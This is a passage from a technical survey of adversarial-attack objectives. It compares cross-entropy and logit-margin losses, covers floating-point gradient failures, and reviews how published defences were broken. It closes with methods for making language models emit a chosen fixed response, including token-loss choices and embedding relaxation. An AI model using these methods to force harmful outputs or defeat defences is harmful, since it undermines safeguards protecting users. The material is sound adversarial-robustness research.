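*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) proposed the same division into classes and proved a narrower result about what a search reaches. In a linear model each $M_j$ is linear, so gradient ascent finds its maximum over any convex set of allowed inputs. The ordinary untargeted margin is the largest of the $M_j$. It has the right global maximum, but it is convex, so gradient ascent can get stuck at a lower local maximum on the edge of the allowed set.

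They measured how often this happens by drawing a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. Where an adversarial input existed, PGD on the margin with two random starts found one in 96.16% of cases. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. Running one search per wrong class always succeeded. The counterexample shows a different failure, in which cross-entropy is highest at an input that the network labels correctly.

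Searching for each wrong class separately takes $K-1$ searches instead of one, or 9 for ten classes and 999 for a thousand. Gowal and colleagues reduce this number by targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. With total computation held equal, targeting the top two wrong classes beat ordinary PGD on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks and all three ImageNet networks they tried. They had tuned ordinary PGD separately, including its choice of loss.

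Targeting all nine wrong classes, again with equal computation, reduced the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks to 44.05% and 53.07%, compared with 44.51% and 53.70% for ordinary PGD. On a network for handwritten digits, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for the targeted attack. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the digit network being far from linear around its inputs, which makes extra random starts more useful than extra targets.

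### How much BETA gains

Robey and colleagues tested BETA on CIFAR-10 with the usual max-norm limit of 8/255. They first attacked four networks, each trained with a different existing form of adversarial training. At each network's best checkpoint, accuracy was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower under 10 steps of BETA than under 40 steps of PGD. The network trained with PGD, for instance, had an accuracy of 43.64% under BETA and 45.91% under PGD.

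BETA took more gradient steps in this comparison, 90 in total (10 for each of nine wrong classes), but it was not always the stronger attack. At the final checkpoint of the PGD-trained network, BETA reduced accuracy to 40.21%, while PGD with 40 steps reduced it to 39.45%.

They also attacked nine of the most robust networks on RobustBench. With 30 steps per class and no restarts, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack and took about a fifth of the time. A simple attack on logit differences can therefore do nearly as well as a complicated ensemble. The result is weaker evidence about cross-entropy, because they did not report untargeted cross-entropy on its own for these networks. The targeted component of AutoAttack, also run for 30 steps, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine.

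Robey and colleagues then used BETA inside adversarial training, while the network continued to minimise cross-entropy. They were studying robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks during training and then declines. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the accuracy of a network trained with PGD fell from 46.74% at its best checkpoint to 39.90% at its last. With 10-step BETA training, accuracy fell only from 45.67% to 45.39%.

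They blame the decline on the attacker's use of cross-entropy. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't show that cross-entropy is the cause, because BETA also searches more thoroughly for adversarial inputs at every training step. At their best checkpoints, the two networks were about equally robust under a stronger attack, with 44.36% for PGD and 44.32% for BETA. Training with BETA was much slower.

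Separate research on consistency examines whether minimising the worst-case loss in training produces a classifier with the fewest worst-case errors. For two classes, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) states that no convex loss guarantees this for every distribution of data. A loss can give this guarantee only if a score of zero does not minimise its expected value when both classes are equally likely, but with a convex loss, zero always does. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) reaches similar negative conclusions about convex losses. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin have the same maximisers, so the attacker's objective does not cause the failure. These results concern the classifier that training produces, and they hold even if the attacker's search is perfect.

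### When cross-entropy and the margin agree

The cross-entropy of the correct class can be written entirely in terms of the logit differences:

$$L = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{M_j}\Big)$$

Let $m$ be the largest difference, the lead of the strongest rival over the correct class. The sum has $K-1$ positive terms, none larger than $e^m$, so

$$\ln(1 + e^m) \le L \le \ln\big(1 + (K-1)e^m\big).$$

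At $m = 0$, where the label changes, these bounds are $\ln 2$ and $\ln K$. With two classes, the bounds are equal for every $m$, and the loss rises and falls with the margin. With more classes, if one other class has nearly all the remaining probability, the loss stays close to the lower bound and the two objectives rank inputs almost identically.

The bounds also limit how much an attacker can lose by using cross-entropy. Suppose some allowed input gives a rival a lead of $m'$. The input that maximises cross-entropy has a loss of at least $\ln(1+e^{m'})$, so by the upper bound its own strongest rival has a lead of at least

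$$m' - \ln(K-1).$$

If some allowed input has a lead above $\ln(K-1)$, the input that maximizes the cross-entropy is therefore also adversarial. This threshold is 0.69 for three classes, 2.20 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. In the counterexample, the largest possible lead is only 0.13. The same argument covers targeted attacks if $m'$ is replaced by the target's lead over the highest-scoring other class.

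If the search finds the true maximum, cross-entropy can therefore miss only adversarial inputs on which the wrong class leads the correct one by a modest amount. This helps explain why cross-entropy often works well. Gowal and colleagues report that cross-entropy and the margin perform about equally well on most models, though the margin does slightly better in some cases. The difference should matter most for networks trained to resist attacks, because an attacker may be unable to produce a large lead on them.

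Xia and colleagues found signs of this in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Some failed attacks raised the cross-entropy at least as much as successful ones. In the ten failures with the largest increases, the probability was spread over several classes and no wrong class dominated, as in the (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) example.

They then attacked five adversarially trained networks under a max-norm limit and counted an image as safe only if it survived every attack. With cross-entropy alone, 61.6% to 62.9% of images survived. With 22 objectives, including cross-entropies and logit differences aimed at single classes, 55.8% to 57.8% survived. Some of that drop may come from making 22 times as many attempts.

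In a later comparison, *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, Xia, Li and Li (2021) ran 100 steps of PGD with each objective on ten robust networks. The margin gave the lower accuracy on all ten, by between 0.04 and 4.85 points. They explain that such a gap could arise because the maximum of a surrogate lies at an input that the network labels correctly, or because the search is worse at finding the maximum of one surrogate than of another. Accuracy figures alone are not enough to distinguish these two causes.

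The distinction also limits a conjecture by Mądry and colleagues, who expected that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better local maxima than PGD. They inferred that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. But an attack on the margin also uses only gradients, and in the counterexample it succeeds at an input with lower cross-entropy than the one where PGD on cross-entropy stops.

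## Vanishing and inaccurate gradients in confident models

Taking the logarithm removes the flat region where an output is unlikely, but cross-entropy is itself almost flat where the output is nearly certain. An untargeted attack starts there, because it raises the cross-entropy of the correct class $y$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_x(-\ln p_y) = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x(z_j - z_y).$$

The weights $p_j$ add up to $1 - p_y$. In a targeted attack, the corresponding weights add up to $1 - p_t$, which is small only after the attack has succeeded.

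### Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic

A small gradient can also be inaccurate, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced $2^{-23}$ (about 0.00000012) apart just above 1. Near zero the spacing is much finer, and the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$.

With two classes and a lead of $m$ for the correct logit, a program typically computes

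$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

Once $m$ exceeds $24 \ln 2$, or about 16.6, $e^{-m}$ is less than half the spacing, $2^{-24}$, so the denominator and $p_y$ both round to exactly 1. The difference $1 - p_y$ is inaccurate well before that, because it can only be a whole number of spacings.

| Lead $m$ | True $1-p_y$ | Computed $1-p_y$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000454 | 0.0000454 | 0.05% |
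| 15 | 0.000000306 | 0.000000358 | 17% |
| 16.5 | 0.0000000683 | 0.000000119 | 75% |
| 17 | 0.0000000414 | 0 | 100% |

If the network has a single output followed by a sigmoid, the whole gradient is multiplied by $1-p_y$. When the lead exceeds 16.6, the computed gradient is exactly zero, and the attack cannot move from its starting point.

With a separate logit for each class, part of the gradient remains nonzero. Floating-point numbers are closely spaced near zero, so the probability of each wrong class stays accurate until its logit is about 103 below that of the correct class, when the probability rounds to zero. The component for the correct class, $p_y - 1$, rounds to zero at a gap of 16.6. Between those two gaps, the computed gradient still raises the logits of the wrong classes but no longer lowers that of the correct one.

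A tiny gradient does not slow a sign step, but a gradient of exactly zero stops it. A sign step also cannot correct a gradient that has the wrong sign. For example, if brightening a pixel slightly raises the correct class's logit twice as much as the rival's, the attacker should darken the pixel. But if the correct class's term in the gradient has rounded to zero, the computed gradient includes only the rival's term, and the sign step brightens the pixel by the full step size instead.

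A program can avoid most of this error by computing $1-p_y$ as the sum of the other probabilities instead of subtracting $p_y$ from 1. The gradient formula above already has this form.

### Defences that only remove the gradient

A defence can look strong simply because it makes a network extremely confident. The historical example is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed. It trains one network with its logits divided by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax, then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender resets the temperature to 1 when using the second network.

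During training, the network learns logits that give sensible probabilities after division by $T$, so the logits are about $T$ times larger than usual. At $T = 100$, an ordinary lead of 5 becomes a lead of 500. Without the division, the wrong classes have probabilities of about $10^{-217}$, which are too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent. An untargeted attack on the cross-entropy then computes a gradient of exactly zero and returns the original image, so the defense appears to work. Scaling all the logits by the same positive constant doesn't change which one is largest, so the decision boundary stays the same.

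A targeted attack can also fail on such a network, depending on how the program computes the logarithm. If the program computes the target's cross-entropy directly from the logits, it gets a finite value, about 500 in this example, and a usable gradient. But if it first stores $p_t$, the stored value is zero, and the logarithm is infinite. Programs often avoid this by replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, which makes the gradient zero.

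Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation by attacking the logit margin, which doesn't involve the softmax. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that a simpler method, dividing the logits by a large constant, also works. Several of the thirteen published defences it examines had a related problem.

One of these, by Pang and colleagues, classifies an image by its distance to a fixed point for each class. The negative distances serve as logits, with the largest typically near 0 and the others near −200. The probability of a class that far behind rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On small colour photographs, dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. The division cannot change any label, so Tramèr and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the original attack had been failing for numerical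 reasons. Rounding was only part of the problem. They got accuracy below 0.5% by dropping the softmax and moving the image's internal representation directly towards the point for each wrong class.

A defence by Verma and Swami combines several networks, each ending in a sigmoid. Their program computed the cross-entropy by taking the logarithm of the sigmoids' outputs, applying a softmax, and taking another logarithm. They reported nearly 40% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by half the full range. That is implausible, because such an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. At a limit of 0.031, they reported 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to below 20% by removing the sigmoids and the first logarithm and attacking the margin. They then reduced it to below 5% by searching separately for each wrong class and using repeated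 random starts.

### The detector of Hu and colleagues

Attack success rates with cross-entropy and with the logit margin usually differ by a few percentage points or less, so a large difference is a sign of a problem with the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found a large difference in the evaluation of *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, a defence by Hu and colleagues (2019). With the change to the input limited to 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with the logit margin.

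The defence tries to detect adversarial inputs with two checks. It rejects an input if random noise changes the network's probabilities too much, or if an attack needs too many gradient steps to change the label. The first check catches inputs close to the decision boundary, and the second catches inputs unusually far from it.

Tramèr and colleagues read the code published by Hu and colleagues and found that its version of PGD took steps proportional to the gradient instead of using only the gradient's sign. For confident predictions, the gradient of the cross-entropy was often $10^{-5}$ or smaller, while near the boundary it could be as large as 1. The gradient of the margin tended to vary by no more than a factor of ten. With a fixed multiplier, cross-entropy steps were therefore far too short at the start of the attack. Hu and colleagues confirmed that they had left out the sign intentionally.

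The omission also affected the defence itself, which uses the same kind of PGD in its second check. The number of steps was supposed to indicate the distance to the boundary, but in an untargeted attack without sign steps it depends at least as much on the network's confidence, because the first steps are very short when the network is confident. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the standard attack.

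To get past both of the defence's checks, the attack first found a very confident adversarial image, then searched the straight line between it and the original for a point neither too close to the decision boundary nor too far from it. This reduced accuracy to 0% on small colour photographs and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector rejected none of the images. The 8.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how robust the defence is.

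### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

The simplest remedy is the logit margin, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, whose gradient has no probability factor. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the gradient by 100 and leaves every sign step unchanged. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) switches to logit-based attacks for this reason on two kinds of network with random weights, whose softmax outputs were highly confident.

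Steps proportional to the gradient still depend on the scale of the margin. Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, one of the losses in AutoAttack. If $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ are the three highest logits, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to the logits, so their ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the ratio unchanged. The loss needs at least three classes, because with two the only available denominator is the margin itself.

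The denominator also depends on the input, so it affects the gradient. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25). The attack therefore lowers the third class's logit as strongly as the correct class's, although this does nothing to change the label. If the second and third logits are equal, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is zero.

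A third approach keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits first. In 2023 Yu and Xu proposed a loss called MIFPE, for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors":

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}} = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}, \quad T = 1.$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy computed from the rescaled logits, and the program treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. After rescaling, the highest logit exceeds the second highest by exactly 1. The top class then has a probability of at most $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so the wrong classes have a combined probability of at least about 0.27, however confident the original network was.

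Rescaling also changes the relative weights of the wrong classes, even in exact arithmetic. If two wrong classes trail by 200 and 210, rescaling reduces the gaps to 1 and 1.05, so the two count almost equally. Gaps of 0.1 and 5 become 1 and 50, so only the first class counts. The attack therefore targets many classes while the network is confident and concentrates on a single class when the input is near the boundary, much as the probability margin does.

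### Choosing the scale to limit the error

Why should $T$ be 1? Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the best value. They multiply the logits by $c = t/\Delta$ and write the gradient as a sum of differences between neighbouring logits in the ranking. Before an untargeted attack succeeds, the important term is the one that closes the gap between the top two, and they bound its relative error by

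$$\delta \le \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{c\,(1-p_{\pi_1})\,\lVert\nabla_x(z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_1})\rVert},$$

where the probability comes from the rescaled logits and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers. The best $t$ is the one that makes the coefficient $c(1-p_{\pi_1})$ largest. If $t$ is too small, $c$ is small, and if $t$ is too large, the softmax saturates. The analysis covers four cases.

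| Phase of the attack | Coefficient to keep large | Best scale |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, before success | $c(1-p_{\pi_1})$ | An intermediate $t$ |
| Untargeted, after success | $c\,p_{\pi_1}$ | As large as underflow allows |
| Targeted, before success | $c(p_{\pi_1}-p_t)$ | As large as underflow allows |
| Targeted, after success | $c(1-p_{\pi_1})$ | An intermediate $t$ |

Underflow means that a positive number becomes too small to store and turns into zero. In the two middle cases, the scale is

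$$t^* = \max\left\{1,\ \frac{\lambda\,(z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_2})}{z_{\pi_1}-z_k}\right\},$$

where $k$ is the correct class in an untargeted attack and the target in a targeted one. The constant $\lambda$ is 16.6 for 16-bit numbers, 103.3 for 32-bit and 744.4 for 64-bit. (The first value matches the 32-bit rounding threshold near 1 only because the smallest positive 16-bit number is also $2^{-24}$.) The proposed loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes $t^*$ before every step.

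In the first case, with two classes, the coefficient is proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$, which is largest at $t = 1.28$, where it is less than 4% above its value at $t = 1$. With nine wrong classes tied for second place, the best $t$ is 2.1 and the gain over $t = 1$ is about 40%. Both gains are tiny compared with the factor of thousands or millions that the original rescaling can recover.

The experimental results support this. Yu and colleagues attacked 30 networks with 100 steps of PGD, using momentum and a decreasing step size. T-MIFPE lowered accuracy by at most 0.19 points more than MIFPE, and it was slightly weaker on the two ImageNet networks. The table shows accuracy under attack for four of the networks. AutoAttack, by comparison, used at least 4,900 steps.

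| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust under the max norm | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, trained by controlling level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| CIFAR-10, trained to maximise distance to the boundary | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
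| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

Cross-entropy fails outright on the second network. The network's accuracy was 81.30% without any attack, and 100 steps on the cross-entropy lowered it by only about 2 points, while the margin lowered it by 41. The steps used only the sign of each gradient component, under a max-norm limit, so the gradient's small size can't be the only cause of the failure.

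T-MIFPE reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy did on 29 of the 30 networks. On the other, a digit classifier, it was 0.01 points behind according to the printed accuracies but 0.19 points ahead according to the printed difference. The two older remedies, the margin loss and DLR, were less consistent. Cross-entropy beat the margin loss on 12 networks, and DLR was weaker than the margin loss on all 30.

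Yu and colleagues attribute the consistent gain over cross-entropy to smaller floating-point errors, but their results don't fit this explanation well. Softmax rounding cannot affect the margin, which contains no exponentials, yet T-MIFPE beat the margin on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks with a max-norm limit, by 0.42 to 2.24 points. The exception was the network on which cross-entropy failed, and rounding is the most plausible cause of that failure. Robust networks also tend to be less confident, and at a logit lead of 3, rounding changes $1-p_y$ by only about one part in a million.

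The bound also assumes a fixed error. That holds for the subtraction $1-p_y$, but most floating-point errors are proportional to the number, so multiplying the whole gradient by a larger $c$ doesn't make it more accurate. The 1 to 3 points gained on most robust networks more likely come from the different weights that rescaling gives to the wrong classes. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help settle this, because it would remove most of the rounding without changing the weights. Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so the two targeted cases remain theoretical.

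### Targeted attacks meant for another network

For a targeted attack, saturation begins after the attack succeeds. This matters in a transfer attack, where the attacker has no access to the network they want to fool, so they build the image on their own network, the source, and hope it also fools the other one. The two networks' boundaries differ slightly, so an image that has barely crossed the source's boundary often fails to transfer, and it helps to keep widening the margin.

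Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked 50 adversarial images built on a single ResNet-50 in *Logit Margin Matters*. With cross-entropy, the target class's logit margin over the other classes grew quickly for the first few steps and then stopped growing, after which the target's logit and the other classes' logits fell together. With two classes, a margin of 6 gives the target a probability of 0.998 and reduces the gradient's weight to 0.002. At a margin of 20, the weight is about two billionths.

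An alternative that Zhao and colleagues had proposed, the logit loss, drops the other classes altogether:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t.$$

The gradient of the logit loss does not fade as the target's probability approaches 1, and in one test the logit margin kept growing. Weng and colleagues instead kept cross-entropy and divided the logits by a constant temperature or by the gap between the top two logits, which is the same rescaling as in MIFPE. They tested the losses on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The table shows how often a second network, DenseNet-121, predicted the target label.

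| Loss | From ResNet-50, 20 steps | From ResNet-50, 300 steps | From VGG-16, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0% | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Logit loss | 31.4% | 71.8% | 13.9% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by the top gap | 33.3% | 76.5% | 14.5% |

After 20 steps the logit loss led cross-entropy by about 4 points, and after 300 steps by 29. The lead would grow this way if cross-entropy stopped making useful progress once the target was nearly certain. The lead also depended on the target class. When the target was the class that the source model ranked last for the clean image, attacks using cross-entropy transferred 7.0% of the time and those using the logit loss 52.4%. When it was the runner-up class, the figures were 77.4% and 83.7%.

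Weng and colleagues blame the vanishing gradient, but their attacks take sign steps, which ignore its size. In exact arithmetic, a sign step on the target's cross-entropy is the same as a sign step that raises

$$z_t - \ln \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j},$$

a smoothed margin that never saturates. Momentum may supply the missing part of the explanation. All the attacks used it, and if a program adds up gradients without first making them the same length, the large early ones can outweigh the tiny later ones and go on determining the signs. A higher temperature would reduce this imbalance. It also gives more weight to the weaker rivals, which may help on a network that ranks them differently.

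Saturation also matters when there is no sign step. Weng and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces adversarial changes for any image. They then measured how often five classifiers, including the one used in training, gave the target label. Dividing the logits by 5 in the generator's training loss raised the average rate from 80.2% to 92.0%.

The objection to the logit loss is that it ignores the other classes. If a change to one pixel raises the target's logit by 1 and the original class's by 3, the loss improves even though the target has fallen 2 further behind. Weng and colleagues observed that the logits of other classes rose considerably during long runs with this loss, though the target's rose faster.

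In Weng and colleagues' tests from ResNet-50, the success rate with cross-entropy peaked at 77.8% at a temperature of 5 and fell to 72.3% at 100, close to the logit loss's 71.8%. Cross-entropy could do better at a moderate temperature because it also lowers the logits of rival classes. At very high temperatures, it treats all the wrong classes about equally. If the last layer's weights for the different classes roughly cancel when added up, as Weng and colleagues assume, its gradient then has almost the same direction as the logit loss's.

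The best temperature depends on the source network. Adversarial examples made on VGG-16 with the logit loss transferred almost twice as often as those made with cross-entropy at a temperature of 5, so ignoring the other classes, as the logit loss does, is not always a disadvantage. Examples made on a fourth network, Inception-v3, transferred no more than about 3% of the time with any loss in the table.

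## Summing the negative log-likelihood over a fixed response

An attack on a language model usually aims at a whole text, such as a particular string of digits, rather than at one label as in an attack on an image classifier. The attacker writes this text in advance and searches for an input that makes the model likely to produce it.

A language model computes the probabilities for each token from the input and all the tokens before it. Let $x$ be the input and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the tokens of the fixed response. By the chain rule of probability, the model gives the whole response the probability

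$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} q_k, \qquad q_k = P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, describes this factorisation as common to all existing neural translation systems, and chat models use it too. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the attacker's objective:

$$L(x) = -\ln P(y \mid x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ln q_k$$

Each $q_k$ is conditioned on the earlier tokens of the response, whether or not the model would have generated them. The attacker can therefore feed the model the input and the complete response together and get all $m$ probabilities in one pass. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses the same calculation to measure memorisation, and reports that one such pass takes less compute than having the model generate the text.

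If the response should stop after its last word, the target must include an end-of-sequence token, as it does in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (He and Glass, 2018). Without that token, $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the response.

If a response has twenty tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.01, the product is $10^{-40}$. The smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, and a computer stores smaller numbers with fewer digits or replaces them with zero. With 23 such tokens, the product is $10^{-46}$, which always rounds to zero. The sum of the negative logarithms is 92.1 for twenty tokens and 105.9 for 23. If the input changes so that one token becomes twice as likely, the sum falls by 0.69, however unlikely the rest of the response is.

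As with a single label, the gradient of $P$ is $P$ times the gradient of $\ln P$. A text's probability is much smaller than a single label's, so the flat region is far flatter. Carlini and Wagner's image attacks probably started from target probabilities of about one in two million, compared with $10^{-40}$ here.

The sum also determines how much each token affects the search. As with a single label, the gradient with respect to the logits at position $k$ is roughly proportional to $1-q_k$. A token with probability 0.99 therefore has almost no influence, while tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and one in a million have about the same influence.

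### Sum or mean

Many programs divide the sum by $m$ and minimise the mean loss per token. For a single response, this doesn't change which input is best, because $m$ is constant. It can change the best input if the objective has a second term. He and Glass add a penalty that favours inputs resembling natural language, and they use means for both terms. If they had summed the loss over a seven-token response and kept the mean for the penalty, the response would have had seven times as much weight relative to the penalty.

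The sum and the mean of the negative log-likelihood can rank responses of different lengths differently. A response of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a higher sum (5.27 nats) than a response of 5 tokens with a probability of 0.45 each (3.99 nats), but a lower mean (0.11 versus 0.80 nats per token).

| Response | Sum | Mean | Probability of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens at 0.9 | 5.27 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
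| 5 tokens at 0.45 | 3.99 | 0.799 | 0.018 |

The short response has the lower sum, so a model that samples its tokens is more likely to produce it, although the long response has the lower mean. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, is certain to reproduce the long response but may miss the short one if some other token has a probability above 0.45.

The mean can also be low because a response is long and mostly predictable. If 99 of 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the last has 0.001, the mean is 0.079, lower than in either row of the table. Greedy decoding would almost certainly miss the last token, and sampling would produce the whole response about once in 2,700 attempts.

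He and Glass noticed this problem and use two tests of whether a response has become likely under sampling. The weaker test compares the response's average log-probability per word with a threshold, and the stronger one requires every word to pass that threshold. The threshold is the model's average log-probability per word on real replies in its test data. For one of their models, this corresponds to a probability of about 2% per word, so a seven-word reply exactly at the threshold would appear about once in 900 billion samples. A response that passes is therefore about as likely per word as an ordinary reply, but a user may never see it.

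### What the sum hides from greedy decoding

Suppose an attacker has two candidate inputs for the same three-token response. Under the first input, another token has a probability of 0.60 at the first position, which makes it more likely than the response's first token.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three tokens | 0.40, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 |
| Total loss | 0.94 | 1.79 |
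| Chance that random sampling gives the response | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Greedy decoding | Misses it | Reproduces it |

The loss ranks A above B. This order is right for random sampling, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the chance of success, but wrong for greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the rival token, and the model then continues from a different text, so the two probabilities of 0.99 never apply.

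A total loss below $\ln 2$ guarantees that greedy decoding produces the whole response. At that loss, the product of the $q_k$ is above 1/2. No $q_k is greater than 1, so each is at least as large as the product and is therefore also above 1/2. Then $y_1$ is the most probable first token, and greedy decoding picks it. The model now has the same context the attacker used to compute $q_2$, so greedy decoding picks $y_2$ as well, and so on to the end of the response.

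The threshold cannot be higher than $\ln 2$, because greedy decoding can fail at a total loss barely above it. This happens when one token in the response has a probability just under 1/2, a rival for its position has just over 1/2, and the rest of the response is nearly certain. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the most probable token has a probability of at least $1/V$, so greedy decoding cannot reproduce a response of $m$ tokens whose loss is above $m \ln V$. For twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the two limits are 0.69 and 216. Between them, the total loss alone does not determine whether greedy decoding reproduces the response.

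The individual terms are more informative than the total. If every token's loss is below $\ln 2$, greedy decoding reproduces the response, however large the total is. A mean below $\ln 2$ doesn't guarantee this when the response has more than one token. Input A has a mean of only 0.31, but greedy decoding from it does not reproduce the response.

A text that greedy decoding always produces can be very improbable under sampling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose most probable token has probability 0.45 at every step. After twenty steps, the greedy text has a total loss of 16, and sampling would produce it about once in 8.6 million attempts.

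Many systems sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely and can change which input has the better chance of success. If every token in the example has only one alternative, A remains more likely to succeed than B until the temperature falls to about 0.37. At 0.25, A succeeds with a probability of 0.16 and B with 0.33. An attacker who knows the temperature can divide the logits by it before computing the loss, which then ranks the inputs correctly for sampling at that temperature.

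### Greedy decoding and sampling in real models

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found a real case like input A. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data, without searching for an input, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. In one example, 49 of the 50 tokens were the model's first choice, given the correct tokens before them, and the other was its second choice. Greedy decoding chose a different token at that point and never returned to the text. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step reproduced all 50 with a probability of 16.2%, which is a total loss of 1.82. A user would need about six attempts on average.

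With greedy decoding, a model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced the continuation for 1.3% of 10,000 emails, and one with 12 billion did so for 3.07%. With enough sampling attempts, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%.

Some texts behaved like input B. When the smaller model had to have at least a 99.9% chance of producing a text at least once across all attempts, sampling needed about 170 attempts per text to match the greedy rate. The two criteria can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B reproduced more emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under sampling, whatever the number of attempts.

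An attacker who cares only about greedy decoding can change the objective so that tokens that are already right count for little. He and Glass multiply a token's loss by a small constant once that token is the most probable one. In the example above, this leaves A with a loss of about 0.92 and B with a loss near zero, which is the right order. The modified loss jumps whenever a token moves into or out of first place, but this does little harm in their search because the search accepts a change only after computing the new loss.

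Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made a similar change in attacks on a speech-recognition network. They searched for the quietest added sound that would make the network transcribe a chosen phrase. Minimising the negative log-probability of the phrase always succeeded, with an average distortion 31 decibels below the recording. But it kept making letters more probable even when they were already correct. They then used a margin loss for each letter, which stops falling once the letter scores above the alternatives. (The sign in their printed formula is reversed.) The average distortion fell to 38 decibels below the recording, less than half the previous amplitude.

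The margin may not account for all of the improvement. The second attack also started from the first attack's result and gave each letter its own constant to balance loudness against success. However, Carlini and Wagner could guarantee its success only against greedy decoding. A decoder that compares several candidate transcriptions often returned something close to the target phrase but not identical.

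The guarantee at $\ln 2$ does not hold for this kind of network. It outputs a letter or a blank for each short slice of sound, then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks. Many sequences can produce the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose there are two slices, and in each a blank has probability 0.6 and the letter "a" has probability 0.4. Every sequence except two blanks produces the phrase "a", so the phrase has probability 0.64 and a loss of 0.45, which is below $\ln 2$. But the most probable sequence is two blanks, so greedy decoding returns an empty phrase.

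### Text has no small steps

A language model's input is a list of integers that identify tokens, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the input in this form. An image attack can change a pixel by a thousandth, but there are no intermediate values between tokens in a vocabulary.

The model's first operation, which looks up a vector called an embedding for each token, offers a way round this. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding texts that activate chosen parts of a model, explains that this lookup is the same as multiplying a table of embeddings by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication still works if the vector's entries are arbitrary real numbers. In this relaxed form, the loss has a gradient that an attacker can use in two ways.

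One way is to treat the relaxed input like an image, optimise it by gradient descent, then convert the result back to tokens. He and Glass tried this on a network trained on technical-support chats. Their harmless targets were 500 ordinary replies that the network had produced by greedy decoding.

| Form of the input | Targets reproduced by greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| Free embedding vectors | 95% |
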